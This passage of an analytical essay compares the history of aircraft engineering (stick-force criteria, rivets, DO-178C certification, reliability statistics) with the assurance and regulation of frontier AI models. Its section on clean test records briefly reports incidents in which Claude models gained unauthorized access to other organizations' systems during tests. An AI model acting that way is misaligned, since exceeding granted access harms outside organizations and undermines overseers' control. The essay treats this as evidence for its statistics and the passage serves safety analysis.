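Engineers at NACA then put recording instruments into airplanes, had test pilots fly set maneuvers, and compared the recordings with the pilots' opinions. By 1941 they had tested 16 airplanes of different types this way. Gilruth (1943), in *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, turned the results into numerical requirements, including how hard a pilot should have to pull on the stick for each extra *g* of acceleration in a turn. In fighters, the pull had to be under 6 pounds per *g*, because pilots considered a greater force heavy. In any airplane, it had to take a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach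 the greatest acceleration the structure could bear, so that nobody would overload the wings by accident. A fighter built for 9 *g* is already at 1 *g* in level flight, so the 30 pounds is spread over the remaining 8 *g*, or just under 4 pounds per *g*. A good fighter therefore needed between about 4 and 6 pounds per *g*.

The tests also showed what designers could ignore. Airplanes tend to rise and fall in a slow oscillation that mathematicians had worked out in detail. This oscillation had no correlation with how well pilots could fly, and Gilruth set no requirement for it.

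### Twenty years of rivets

Early metal airplanes had rivets with domed heads, which caused drag. A flush rivet avoids this by sitting in a cone-shaped hollow, but the skin was usually no more than a millimeter thick and the hollow could weaken it. Several manufacturers worked on the problem together from 1930 to 1950. *Invention of Flush Riveting*, an amateur airplane builder's summary of Vincenti's chapter, mentions that the angle of the rivet head ranged from 78 to 130 degrees before the industry settled on 100. The builder adds that flush riveting also required new tools and a great deal of strength testing. *Flush Riveting Considerations for Quantity Production* (Berlin, 1939) covers tools, not aerodynamics or strength. Mechanics also had to learn by feel how hard to press, which a drawing can't convey.

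### Jackson's argument for specialists

Jackson uses these cases to argue that dependability comes from *artifact specialization*, in which a lasting community devotes itself to one class of product. Civil engineers, for example, do not design cars. The specialists are responsible for the whole product, including all its effects on people. They study specific products, including failures, and teach their successors what they learn. Such a community eventually produces normal design.

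A design can take a long time to become well understood, even when the product sells. Karl Benz applied for the patent on his first car in 1886, solved its steering problem about five years later, and gave his 1893 model four wheels. An international car industry existed by about 1905, but Jackson dates normal automobile design, when engineers had settled how to make a car, only to the 1920s. Heavy sales of AI products since 2022 are therefore weak evidence that their design is settled.

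Jackson's argument has a gap because he draws mostly on fields that succeeded. A rich and stable market could produce both long-lived specialists and dependable products, and he offers no comparison that would separate this explanation from his own. But his proposed mechanism is plausible, and the three aviation cases fit it well.

The difficulty with frontier models is deciding whether the artifact is the model or the whole system it is used in. If a hospital uses a model to summarize patient records, it is easy for nobody to take responsibility for the whole system, because the developer specializes in building models and the hospital in running its wards.

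Programming is a better case. Jackson cites the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who thought the Linux community succeeded because the people who built Linux also used it and knew from their own work what they needed. Jackson thinks specialization has been effective in compilers and databases for much the same reason. Neither was writing about AI agents, but the people who build coding agents use them all day, which helps explain why those agents are closer to a normal design than agents for hospitals or banks.

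### How AI developers learn about their designs

In AI, the *ablation* experiment is similar to parameter variation. Researchers train one model with some component or source of data, train another without it, and compare the two. The scaling-law research behind Chinchilla, which used about 400 models, is even closer to what Durand did, because it aimed to predict a large model from a family of small ones.

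Ablations can miss how design choices interact. A developer with ten yes-or-no choices can test each one separately with 11 training runs, including a baseline run, but testing every combination takes 1,024. Two changes that each help a little may do harm together, and the 11 runs would not show it.

Applying results from the small model to the large one is a harder problem. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes how research engineers use experiments to judge whether a theory is good enough to design with. By that standard, scaling laws are a useful theory of a model's average loss. But nobody has an equivalent formula for predicting whether a model will deceive its user or misuse a password. A safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one because of something that made no difference at the smaller size, as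 happened with the propeller tips.

Benchmarks are the AI counterpart of Gilruth's stick forces. Gilruth started with what pilots cared about and looked for measurements that matched, whereas many benchmark designers start with questions that are easy to score. Epoch AI came closer to his approach when it tested models on its own staff's work.

Incident reports are less developed. Public collections of AI incidents rely heavily on the news, so they tend to describe the harm better than the cause. Jackson contrasts software with civil engineering, where students can learn from the University of California, Berkeley's large library of slides of real bridges and buildings, arranged by type of structure. Investigators usually can't draw such a specific lesson from an AI incident because, as with the Therac-25's software, they have no standard part to attach it to.

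Developers also publish long documents, often called system cards, that report the results of many tests on their new models. These are informative, but the company decides what to include. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for instance, left out the model's size and the details of its training data. Durand and Lesley published enough for another laboratory to repeat their work, including drawings of their propellers, descriptions of their instruments, and an estimate that their engine had lost about 3.5% of its power between calibrations.

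Vincenti sorted what engineers know into six categories. Applied to frontier models, which he did not do, they look roughly like this:

| Category | Example from aircraft | State for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts (operational principles and normal configurations) | How a wing lifts, and where the tail goes | Good for architecture and training, mostly missing for learned workings |
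| Criteria and specifications | Under 6 pounds of stick force per g | Many test scores, few agreed limits |
| Theoretical tools | The propeller formula | Scaling laws for loss, little for behavior |
| Quantitative data | The propeller catalog | Plentiful, but often private or about models no longer in use |
| Practical considerations | How mechanics will build and maintain the airplane | Growing quickly for coding agents, thin for most other jobs |
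| Design instrumentalities (ways of thinking, judgment) | A designer's eye for a bad layout | Real, but concentrated in a few companies |

*Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* would add a seventh category for explicit procedures that one engineer can teach another. Frontier developers are strongest in this category, since they have detailed procedures for preparing data, training models and testing them.

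The thin row for theory is less of a problem than it looks. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview with Invention & Technology, Vincenti said that you have to look hard for cases where the theory was well worked out before the practice. People built steam engines first, and thermodynamics began as an attempt to explain them.

Even a design that few others copy can produce useful knowledge. In the 1840s Robert Stephenson designed a railway bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales made of enormous iron box beams, with trains running inside them. To design it, his team had to learn how thin metal walls buckle. Engineers built only a few more bridges of this kind, but designers of cranes, ships and eventually airplanes used that knowledge. If a preference for normal design stopped people from trying radical designs even in research, they would miss some of the knowledge that later normal designs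 need.

### Software engineers have absorbed AI before

A more optimistic view is that AI will become ordinary engineering, as it has several times already. Kang and Shaw (2024) point out in *tl;dr* that software engineers have repeatedly adopted ideas from AI that seemed radical or impractical at first. One was the linked list, which stores with each item the location of the next. Early programmers were shocked that storing these locations took up half of a computer's memory, but within a few years the linked list had proved its worth. Garbage collection, which automatically frees memory a program no longer needs, also came from AI research.

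Kang and Shaw think the usual complaints about today's models are also familiar from other software. Models are opaque, but programmers already use many components whose code they never read. Cloud services change without notice, as models do when their developers retrain them. And engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, using redundancy, runtime checks, and barriers between components.

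This is a good argument about the product around the model, but it works less well for the model itself. Programmers came to trust garbage collection because someone could state what it must do (never free memory that the program can still reach) and explain how it does it. A programmer who hasn't read a component's code could, in principle, ask someone who has. Nobody has that kind of understanding of a frontier model. Kang and Shaw accept that generative AI lacks precise specifications, and propose judging it by its fitness for purpose, with stricter checks where failures are serious and people supervise less. So engineers may develop a normal design for containing a model well before they have one for the model itself.

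### Could AI compress decades into months?

The strongest objection to applying this history to AI is that designs took a long time to understand because experiments were slow. Durand had to have every propeller made. Vincenti recalled that in his years at NACA some calculations took weeks or months that a computer now does in seconds. Many AI experiments take days, a company can run thousands at once, and AI agents can increasingly write the code, run the tests and analyze the results. On this view, frontier models need not take as long to become well understood as the car did.

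The objection is right about a large part of the work. How much it shortens the whole depends on the part that doesn't speed up. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, a job that used to take $T$ years takes

$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{s}\right)$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The flying-qualities research took about 25 years. With experiments 100 times faster, it would have taken about a year and a half if experiments were 95% of the work, just over five years if they were 80%, and more than twelve if they were half. Nobody knows the fraction for AI, and it surely varies with the job. It may be very high for programming, where a computer can check much of the result.

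Learning about the world outside the computer is still slow. Kang and Shaw cite a National Academies study finding that bugs in the code caused only about 3% of software accidents. The rest came from poor understanding of requirements and from usability problems. In 1993 a Lufthansa airliner ran off the end of a wet runway, and two people died. Engineers had designed its software on the assumption that the wheels would spin fast enough once the airplane was on the ground, but the wheels slid on a film of water. The engineers could have run any number of simulations based on that assumption without finding the mistake.

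Large numbers of users help, because a million people can find a common failure in an afternoon. But some problems take years to appear, however many users there are. For example, a hospital's staff might stop checking a system's answers after two years of working with one that is nearly always right. The need for stable airplanes also took years to discover, because it depended on what pilots came to do with airplanes over 15 years.

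The model also changes while people are learning about it. Gilruth's numbers applied to airplanes with a single wing and a tail at the back, and manufacturers kept building airplanes like that. Kang and Shaw note that retraining a language model isn't guaranteed to preserve its old behavior, or even to improve it at everything. Faster research makes this worse if companies use it to release models sooner. What developers learn about training and about the surrounding software mostly carries over to the next model, but a hospital's experience of the old model's mistakes may not.

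Secrecy also slows the process. NACA published its results openly, the Army and private companies lent it airplanes to measure, and rival manufacturers cooperated on rivets. Frontier AI companies keep much of what they know to themselves, so several may have to make the same discovery separately. Some of the knowledge isn't even written down. Kang and Shaw describe how the reasons behind a software design are lost when the engineers who remember them leave. AI agents that log every experiment could help a company preserve this knowledge, but the logs would help competitors and regulators only if the company shared them.

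The decades it can take to understand a design well could well shrink to months for coding agents, but probably not for systems whose failures depend on how people behave over years. Buyers have some control over how well they come to understand a system. A hospital that keeps the same version of a model for three years will learn far more about how it fails than one that upgrades every few months, but it will miss three years of improvements.

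## Setting safety criteria when existing standards do not fit

Even when engineers understand a design well, someone has to decide how safe it must be. For an established product, laws and technical standards settle most of this before the designer starts work. Van Gorp and Van de Poel use the term *regulative framework* for the legislation and standards that apply to a class of products, together with certifying organizations' interpretations of them. The term does not cover a company's private rules.

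### Two projects with rules and two without

Van Gorp studied four Dutch design projects by observing the teams, reading their design documents and interviewing the engineers. Two of the designs were normal: the pipes and pressure vessels of a chemical plant, and an arched bridge over a canal in Amsterdam. The other two, a very light family car and a composite truck trailer, were radical.

The piping engineers had the most help from existing rules. A European directive on pressure equipment sets the requirements, technical standards prescribe particular hardware and calculations, and an appointed organization checks the design. Engineers who follow the European standards can presume that their design complies with the directive. The bridge engineers took their strength calculations from the Dutch building decree and the standards it refers to.

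The car team, mostly students at Delft University of Technology, wanted a family car that weighed no more than 400 kilograms, about a third of the usual weight. People in such a car come off worse in a crash with a heavier one. Suppose it hits a 1,200-kilogram car head-on, both are traveling at 50 kilometers an hour, and the wrecks lock together. Conservation of momentum gives their speed after the crash:

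$$v = \frac{1200 \times 50 - 400 \times 50}{1200 + 400} = 25 \text{ km/h}$$

The wrecks move in the direction the heavy car was going, so its speed has changed by 25 km/h. The light car has gone from 50 forward to 25 backward, a change of 75. (The figures are an illustration, not the team's.)

The team rejected the standard European crash tests, in which a 400-kilogram car could not do very well. It argued that the tests lead to heavy cars in which people feel safe, and that a good result does not guarantee protection in a crash with a tree or a lamppost. The team made its own rules instead. One was to choose the lighter of any two options. Another was to make the driver feel a little vulnerable, because team members had noticed that they took more risks in modern cars than in an old Citroën 2CV.

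The rules for trailers are written for metal, so they did not fit the team's composite trailer. For instance, a rule may refer to "the stress in the material", but the different parts of a composite carry different stresses, so there is no single figure to calculate. The engineers kept the legal limits on weight and height and ignored the rest of the framework. They took safety to mean that the trailer would not break. Nobody at the company had experience with traffic safety, and the team neglected it, although a turning truck can kill a cyclist the driver has not seen.

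Van Gorp and Van de Poel conclude that the normal projects took their safety criteria from a regulative framework, while the radical ones relied mainly on norms the team developed from its members' education, design experience and personal experience. The framework's broad aims, such as safety, still applied to the radical designs, but its detailed rules no longer worked.

Four cases are not many, and the difference may partly reflect how far each project had gotten. The car was a university project and the trailer a feasibility study, so neither team was about to submit a vehicle for inspection. But a stress rule written for metal would have been just as useless for a composite trailer on its way to market.

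### Gaps in the rules, and rules that are wrong

The normal projects had gaps too. The pressure directive requires a risk analysis, but the framework does not define which accidents to consider. The engineers usually relied on company standards to decide this or, if those did not help, asked the customer or the certifying organization. The bridge's arches were shallow enough for people to climb, and no rule covered whether the designers should prevent this. Rules did cover the safety of construction workers, but the designers made the required list of risks and left the rest to the contractor. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Ethical issues in engineering design*, a summary of Van Gorp's doctoral research, adds that parts of the frameworks were inconsistent or ambiguous, and that it was unclear whether everyone affected accepted them.

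Even so, a framework gives the public a reason to trust engineers it has never met. Someone who crosses the bridge doesn't need to know whether its designers were conscientious, because recognized public bodies approved the rules they followed. A radical design lacks this basis for trust, and Van Gorp and Van de Poel think its designers carry more of the moral responsibility themselves. They suggest, without developing the idea, that trust might then require engineers to consider perspectives from outside the team; a cyclist's, for example, would have improved the trailer project.

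They do not conclude that radical design is morally worse. It can be warranted when there are good reasons to doubt the framework itself. Their example is crash rules that mainly cover the people inside the car and largely leave out cyclists and pedestrians. In the car project, the objection to these rules came first and helped make the design radical. The objection is fair, but a flaw in the old standard is not evidence that the new design is safe, and the people in the light car would still face that change of 75 km/h.

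### What inspectors ask of flight software

Aviation regulators now have much the same problem with AI as the trailer team described by Van Gorp and Van de Poel had with its design. Aviation rules assume that people wrote the software, but manufacturers want to install neural networks.

The rules they are trying to extend have worked extremely well. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

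The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which both American and European regulators accept. It assigns software a level according to the harm its failure could do, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and higher levels require more evidence. *Traceability* is central to the standard. Engineers must be able to follow each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

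In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA researcher Goodloe calls a requirement an *actionable specification* when engineers can state it precisely enough to build to. Such a requirement says that if one condition holds when the program starts, another must hold when it finishes. For example, a warning must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers can also use the specification to identify wrong behavior, such as a warning at 3,000 feet.

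Inspectors then want to know whether the tests have exercised the code thoroughly. For the most critical software, each condition in a decision must be shown to change the outcome by itself. The wheels warning needs three tests:

| Below 500 feet? | Wheels up? | Warning sounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |

The method catches unintended functions by checking whether tests drawn from the requirements run all of the code. If some code never runs, either the tests are incomplete or the program contains something nobody asked for.

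Existing standards do not transfer easily to neural networks. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. Developers may have gigabytes of photographs, but no statement from which an engineer could derive the network's weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that the usual test of coverage also becomes worthless, because every input exercises all the neurons (the network's small computing units) to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

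### One network at three levels

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, worked through DO-178C for a hypothetical system that recognizes airport signs during taxiing. They trained a small network on 500 pictures, mostly from a flight simulator, and tested it on other simulated pictures and about 50 frames from real cockpit videos. The network found more than 99% of the signs, and the requirement was 95%.

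The network can serve three purposes, and the level depends on the purpose:

| What the system does with a sign | Level | Result under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it aloud to the pilot | D | The network can meet the objectives |
| Brakes the aircraft if the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign | C | Some objectives need a substitute |
| Helps steer an aircraft with no pilot | B or A | Some objectives need a substitute |

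To meet the level D objectives, the researchers treated the training pictures as part of the requirements and had colleagues review them. From level C up, the standard also requires coverage of the code's structure and checks on detailed, low-level requirements, but the network has no suitable equivalent of either. The researchers were still evaluating substitutes, such as an alarm triggered when the network's internal activity leaves its normal range.

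The level D result is encouraging, but it is due in large part to level D's lenient requirements. Fifty real frames are too few to establish a low failure rate, and the researchers say they meant to demonstrate the concept rather than test exhaustively. The comparison across levels is more useful because it shows that the same weights can be acceptable for one job and unacceptable for another.

### Training data as a specification

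The National Academies report explains that a specification made of examples instead of written requirements is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the network will respond sensibly to inputs that fall between the examples, but it may have learned a shortcut. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

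Training also tends to reduce the average error, which can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose a network is right 99.9% of the time in ordinary weather and 50% of the time in heavy snow, and that one picture in a thousand shows heavy snow. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.999 \times 0.999 + 0.001 \times 0.5 \approx 0.9985$$

A sign-recognition system could meet a 99% accuracy requirement overall and still miss half the signs in a snowstorm. The National Academies report concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards for reasons like this. It recommends dividing the *operating domain* (the stated conditions for a system's use) into scenarios, each with enough data and its own accuracy target. A separate team should set its own requirements for the test data and collect that data.

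That would deal with the snowstorm only if someone had thought of snow. The report acknowledges that developers can't check before deployment whether their data varies in all the ways that will matter. Aircraft designers have faced the same problem, as the Lufthansa accident on the wet runway showed, but they could at least read the rule in the software and identify its assumptions.

Some networks avoid much of the problem because they replace a calculation that engineers already know how to specify. For example, Collins Aerospace agreed with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how to certify a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network does the job of a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can in principle compare the two answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company and the FAA deliberately chose a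 level D function for the trial.

Goodloe recommends concentrating on systems that have actionable specifications. This comes close to a preference for normal design, although Goodloe doesn't use the term and the network inside may still be opaque. The engineers keep the older design's way of knowing when the answer is wrong.

### Where aviation's new rules stand

An industry committee has been working on a standard for learned components since 2019. Its draft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers data collection, training and the transfer of the finished model to the aircraft's computer. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only networks that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before use, and it will not cover anything above level C. One ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments.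 The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules at the same time. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal among its recent work. The agency had also issued draft guidance that June. According to EASA (2026), the guidance extends to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to operations where no person may be present. It is exploratory and not yet a route to approval.

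The FAA prefers to settle individual cases first and write general rules later. It worries mainly that the ED-324 draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished system. It wants measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The FAA has a point, because a team can follow every step of a good process and still produce a network that relies on an irrelevant cue, such as snow.

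A third approach starts from the purpose of the old rules. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes three "overarching properties" that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. The intended behavior must be the right one, the system must carry it out under foreseeable conditions, and anything else in the system must not cause unacceptable harm. An applicant can propose its own evidence for each property. This is consistent with Van Gorp and Van de Poel's finding that the aims of a framework outlast its detailed rules. For a frontier model, the last property would be the hardest to show, because nobody can list everything else that the model has learned to do.

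Luettig and colleagues also describe a chicken-and-egg problem. Standards usually record good practice, which comes from flying, but nothing may fly without certification. Starting with minor functions is a sensible way to gain experience, but it is slow, and a standard may be out of date by the time it is published.

Aviation already accepts some equipment that performs correctly only with a certain probability. One requirement for satellite navigation, for example, is accuracy to within 0.124 nautical miles 95% of the time. Engineers know a good deal about why a satellite fix drifts and can say in advance when to distrust it. Neural networks pose a further difficulty because engineers know much less about when they will fail.

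### Frontier developers write their own criteria

The first edition of ED-324, an aviation standard, would not cover today's frontier models, because reinforcement learning is a large part of their training. Most of these models will never be used in aircraft, but no other industry has a mature standard for general-purpose models either, so developers have written their own.

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. These safety frameworks mostly work like this:

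1. The company names abilities that could lead to very serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. It describes a threshold for each ability.
3. It tests new models to see whether they have reached the threshold.
4. If a model has, the company applies stronger safeguards before it goes further.

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI set one threshold at the point where a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's staff have to decide how much help is meaningful, with whatever outside advice they choose to take. The students in Delft had to make the same kind of judgment about how vulnerable a driver should feel.

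The resemblance to Van Gorp's internal team norms is close in other ways. The company writes the criteria, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can revise the document. The criteria also reflect what its staff know and worry about. The trailer engineers understood structures and neglected cyclists. A laboratory full of specialists in catastrophic risk could similarly write an excellent threshold for biological weapons and give little thought to a nurse who stops checking a model's summaries. (Companies have other policies for everyday harms, but those seldom come with comparable thresholds.)

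AI developers publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can criticize them and competitors can copy them. The frameworks have come to resemble one another, and standards usually grow out of this kind of shared practice. They are therefore more than the opinions of the people who drafted them.

Their greatest weakness is that a company can change them on its own. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the statement's organizers cited this decision as one of their reasons.

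Anthropic's argument may be right. OpenAI's 2025 framework had already allowed for looser requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. But the argument shows why an internal norm is a poor basis for public trust. A piping company can't skip a pressure test just because a competitor did. The regulative framework requires the test of every company, which removes most of the reason to skip it.

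### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union has built part of such a framework. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. For the most capable models, the code requires a written safety framework, an assessment of specified risks (including cyberattacks and loss of human control), reports to the EU's AI Office, and in many cases outside evaluation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

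The code still leaves the central criterion to the developer, which defines its own levels of risk and explains which it considers acceptable. The pressure directive similarly requires a risk analysis without specifying which accidents to consider. Pipes, however, are also subject to detailed rules about materials and calculations, which have no equivalent for frontier models.

One provision comes close to an official preference for normal design by letting a developer do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests and have no known differences, such as in architecture or behavior, that could be expected to raise the risk. This is a sensible way to reward familiar designs, but it doesn't help a company trying to build the most capable model yet.

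Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

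Outside auditors could supply some of the perspective the trailer team lacked, especially if they design their own tests, as the National Academies report recommends for verification teams. Common minimum standards would also make it harder for one company to lower its own. OpenAI's leaders have separately proposed agreed limits on capability. But internal controls govern how a company works, so the FAA's complaint about ED-324 could apply here too. A company might keep excellent records, give its safety team real authority, and still release a model that does something nobody tested for.

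The deadlines are also in an awkward order, with the auditors due a month before the minimum standards. Until those standards exist, the auditors will have little to audit against except each company's own rules.

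## How much safety can be shown

An auditor who has a safety criterion still needs evidence that the system meets it. *Assurance* is the justified claim that a system's harmful failures stay below a stated rate. A system with weak assurance may still be safe. The simplest way to get evidence is to run the system many times and count the failures.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every trial has the same probability $p$ of a harmful failure, and the outcome of one trial does not affect another. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. To get a bound at 95% confidence, find the value of $p$ at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

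$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

300 trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

For a machine that runs continuously, safety is measured per hour rather than per trial. Commercial aircraft must keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion hours. Showing that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. The requirement is not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that if a system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many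 critical systems, so the overall risk would be higher.

AI agents do many more trials than aircraft, but this helps only so much, because they also do many more tasks once in use. After a million tasks without a harmful failure, the upper bound on an agent's failure rate is three in a million. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, that bound still allows 30 harmful failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tasks. An agent this popular could build up that record in three days, but only by being tested on its customers.

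The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers generate their million tasks from 1,000 templates, and the agent does much the same thing on every task from a given template. They then have little more than 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 0.3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

Failures do cluster in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only those three and a fourth that the first search had missed, a rate of one in 120 million. Neither figure would predict how often customers will see such incidents, because all four happened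 in tests built by one outside partner. The missed incident also shows that these counts include only the failures someone noticed.

### Even odds of another thousand hours

Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely a clean record is to continue. They treated an observer's uncertainty about the failure rate as a probability distribution and updated it on the record. For an observer who starts out with no idea of the rate, the chance of getting through another $t$ hours after $t_0$ clean ones is

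$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. After a thousand clean hours, the observer therefore has only even odds of a thousand more, and can be 95% sure of only the next 53. The result for $n$ clean trials is essentially the same. This method and the 95% bound measure different things, but Littlewood and Strigini note that they generally agree to within a factor of ten.

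Fixing each failure as it appears makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In one program, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest are harder to find because they cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which is a worry when the fix is to retrain a model.

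Computing is much cheaper now than in 1993, and an AI company could run a billion simulated tasks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation makes far more testing feasible, but add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test setup is faithful and whether the program that judges the results is right. A grading program that misses one harmful action in a hundred, at random, hardly changes the bound. But if it misses every action of a certain kind, no number of tests will reveal those failures. The 2011 article also explains that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Some readers had thought the earlier paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

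### How normal design gets around the limit

Aircraft manufacturers have other evidence of safety, so they do not test for 340,000 years. For instance, they can bend a wing in a test rig well past the greatest load they expect in flight. A wing that survives the larger load will survive smaller ones, so one test provides evidence about millions of flights. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this seldom works for software. Software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and there is usually no single stress that a tester can increase.

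Engineers can still examine a design and become confident that it contains no dangerous faults, and they can combine that confidence with test results. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby state in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025) that an engineer who is 95% confident of having no faults can expect $n$ hours without a failure to be followed by about $10n$ more.

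A simplified calculation shows why. Let $q$ be the engineer's confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and let $x$ be the chance that a faulty system would get through the first $n$ hours anyway. Then the chance of another $10n$ clean hours is

$$P = \frac{q + (1-q)\,x^{11}}{q + (1-q)\,x}$$

With $q = 0.95$, the least favorable value of $x$ is about 0.78, and $P$ is still 96%. With $q = 0.5$, $P$ is about 60% in the worst case. The observer who starts with no idea gets 1 in 11, or 9%. The test adds very little to the 95% the engineer started with, so almost all the confidence comes from having understood the design.

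A manufacturer can also build assurance in stages, rather than for a fleet's whole lifetime at the start. Few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so confidence in the next 100,000 hours may be enough, and 10,000 hours of testing can provide it. The first year's record then supports confidence in the second year, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby call this *bootstrapping*. Philip Koopman, a self-driving-car researcher, objects that it exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this but consider it acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerably low.

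AI companies often release a new model to a few users before releasing it to more, which resembles bootstrapping. But they do not have an engineer's 95% confidence that the model contains no dangerous faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it rests on that sort of justified confidence but rejects it when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Gradual release of a frontier model is closer to the kind he rejects.

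Littlewood and Strigini come close to recommending normal design without using the term. They advise engineers to reuse trusted designs, avoid needless complexity and prefer "an evolutionary rather than revolutionary approach", because the resulting products are more dependable and easier to validate. They also note that software is often used in radically new systems, where knowledge of earlier successes is of little help. But they don't think good practice alone can show that a complex program meets a one-in-a-billion requirement.

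The aviation record suggests that the practice works anyway, up to a point. A companion paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), states that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. The problems have been in the requirements themselves. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Understanding a mechanism protects well against faults inside it, but not against hazards that nobody thought of.

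### When a new model can inherit the old one's record

An engineer who cannot test a new product for long enough may be able to use the record of similar products instead. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this record may be too small a sample, and that the new product may differ from the old ones in a way that matters. They knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, such as one that lands an aircraft automatically and one that moves the control surfaces in ordinary flight.

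Even without that problem, a short run of successes is weak evidence. If a development method has produced $n$ successful products out of $n$, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next one will succeed is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Ten safe models in a row would give a probability of 11/12 that the next one is safe, which leaves about an 8% chance that it is not. This also assumes that people know the first ten met the requirement, which they might not if the requirement is a very low failure rate.

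A series of small improvements does better if each version runs long enough to build up a convincing record before the next change. For this to work, Littlewood and Strigini require the parts to interact in simple, well-understood ways. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that was not designed for it, even in an ordinary machine. Applied to AI, which they were not discussing, their argument suggests roughly this:

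| What the developer changes | What evidence carries over |
|---|---|
| The chat window, with the same weights | Most of the evidence about the model's answers |
| The tools, such as new permission to send email | Evidence about how well it writes, but little about the harm it could now do |
| The weights, by further training | Some, but any behavior may have changed, so the developer should repeat the old tests |
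| The whole model, by training a larger one in the same way | Mainly the record of the training process, as in the formula above |

The European code's allowance for models that are "similarly safe or safer" fits the upper rows better than the last one. It requires that there be no *known* differences that would raise the risk, which is a weaker condition than understanding what the differences do.

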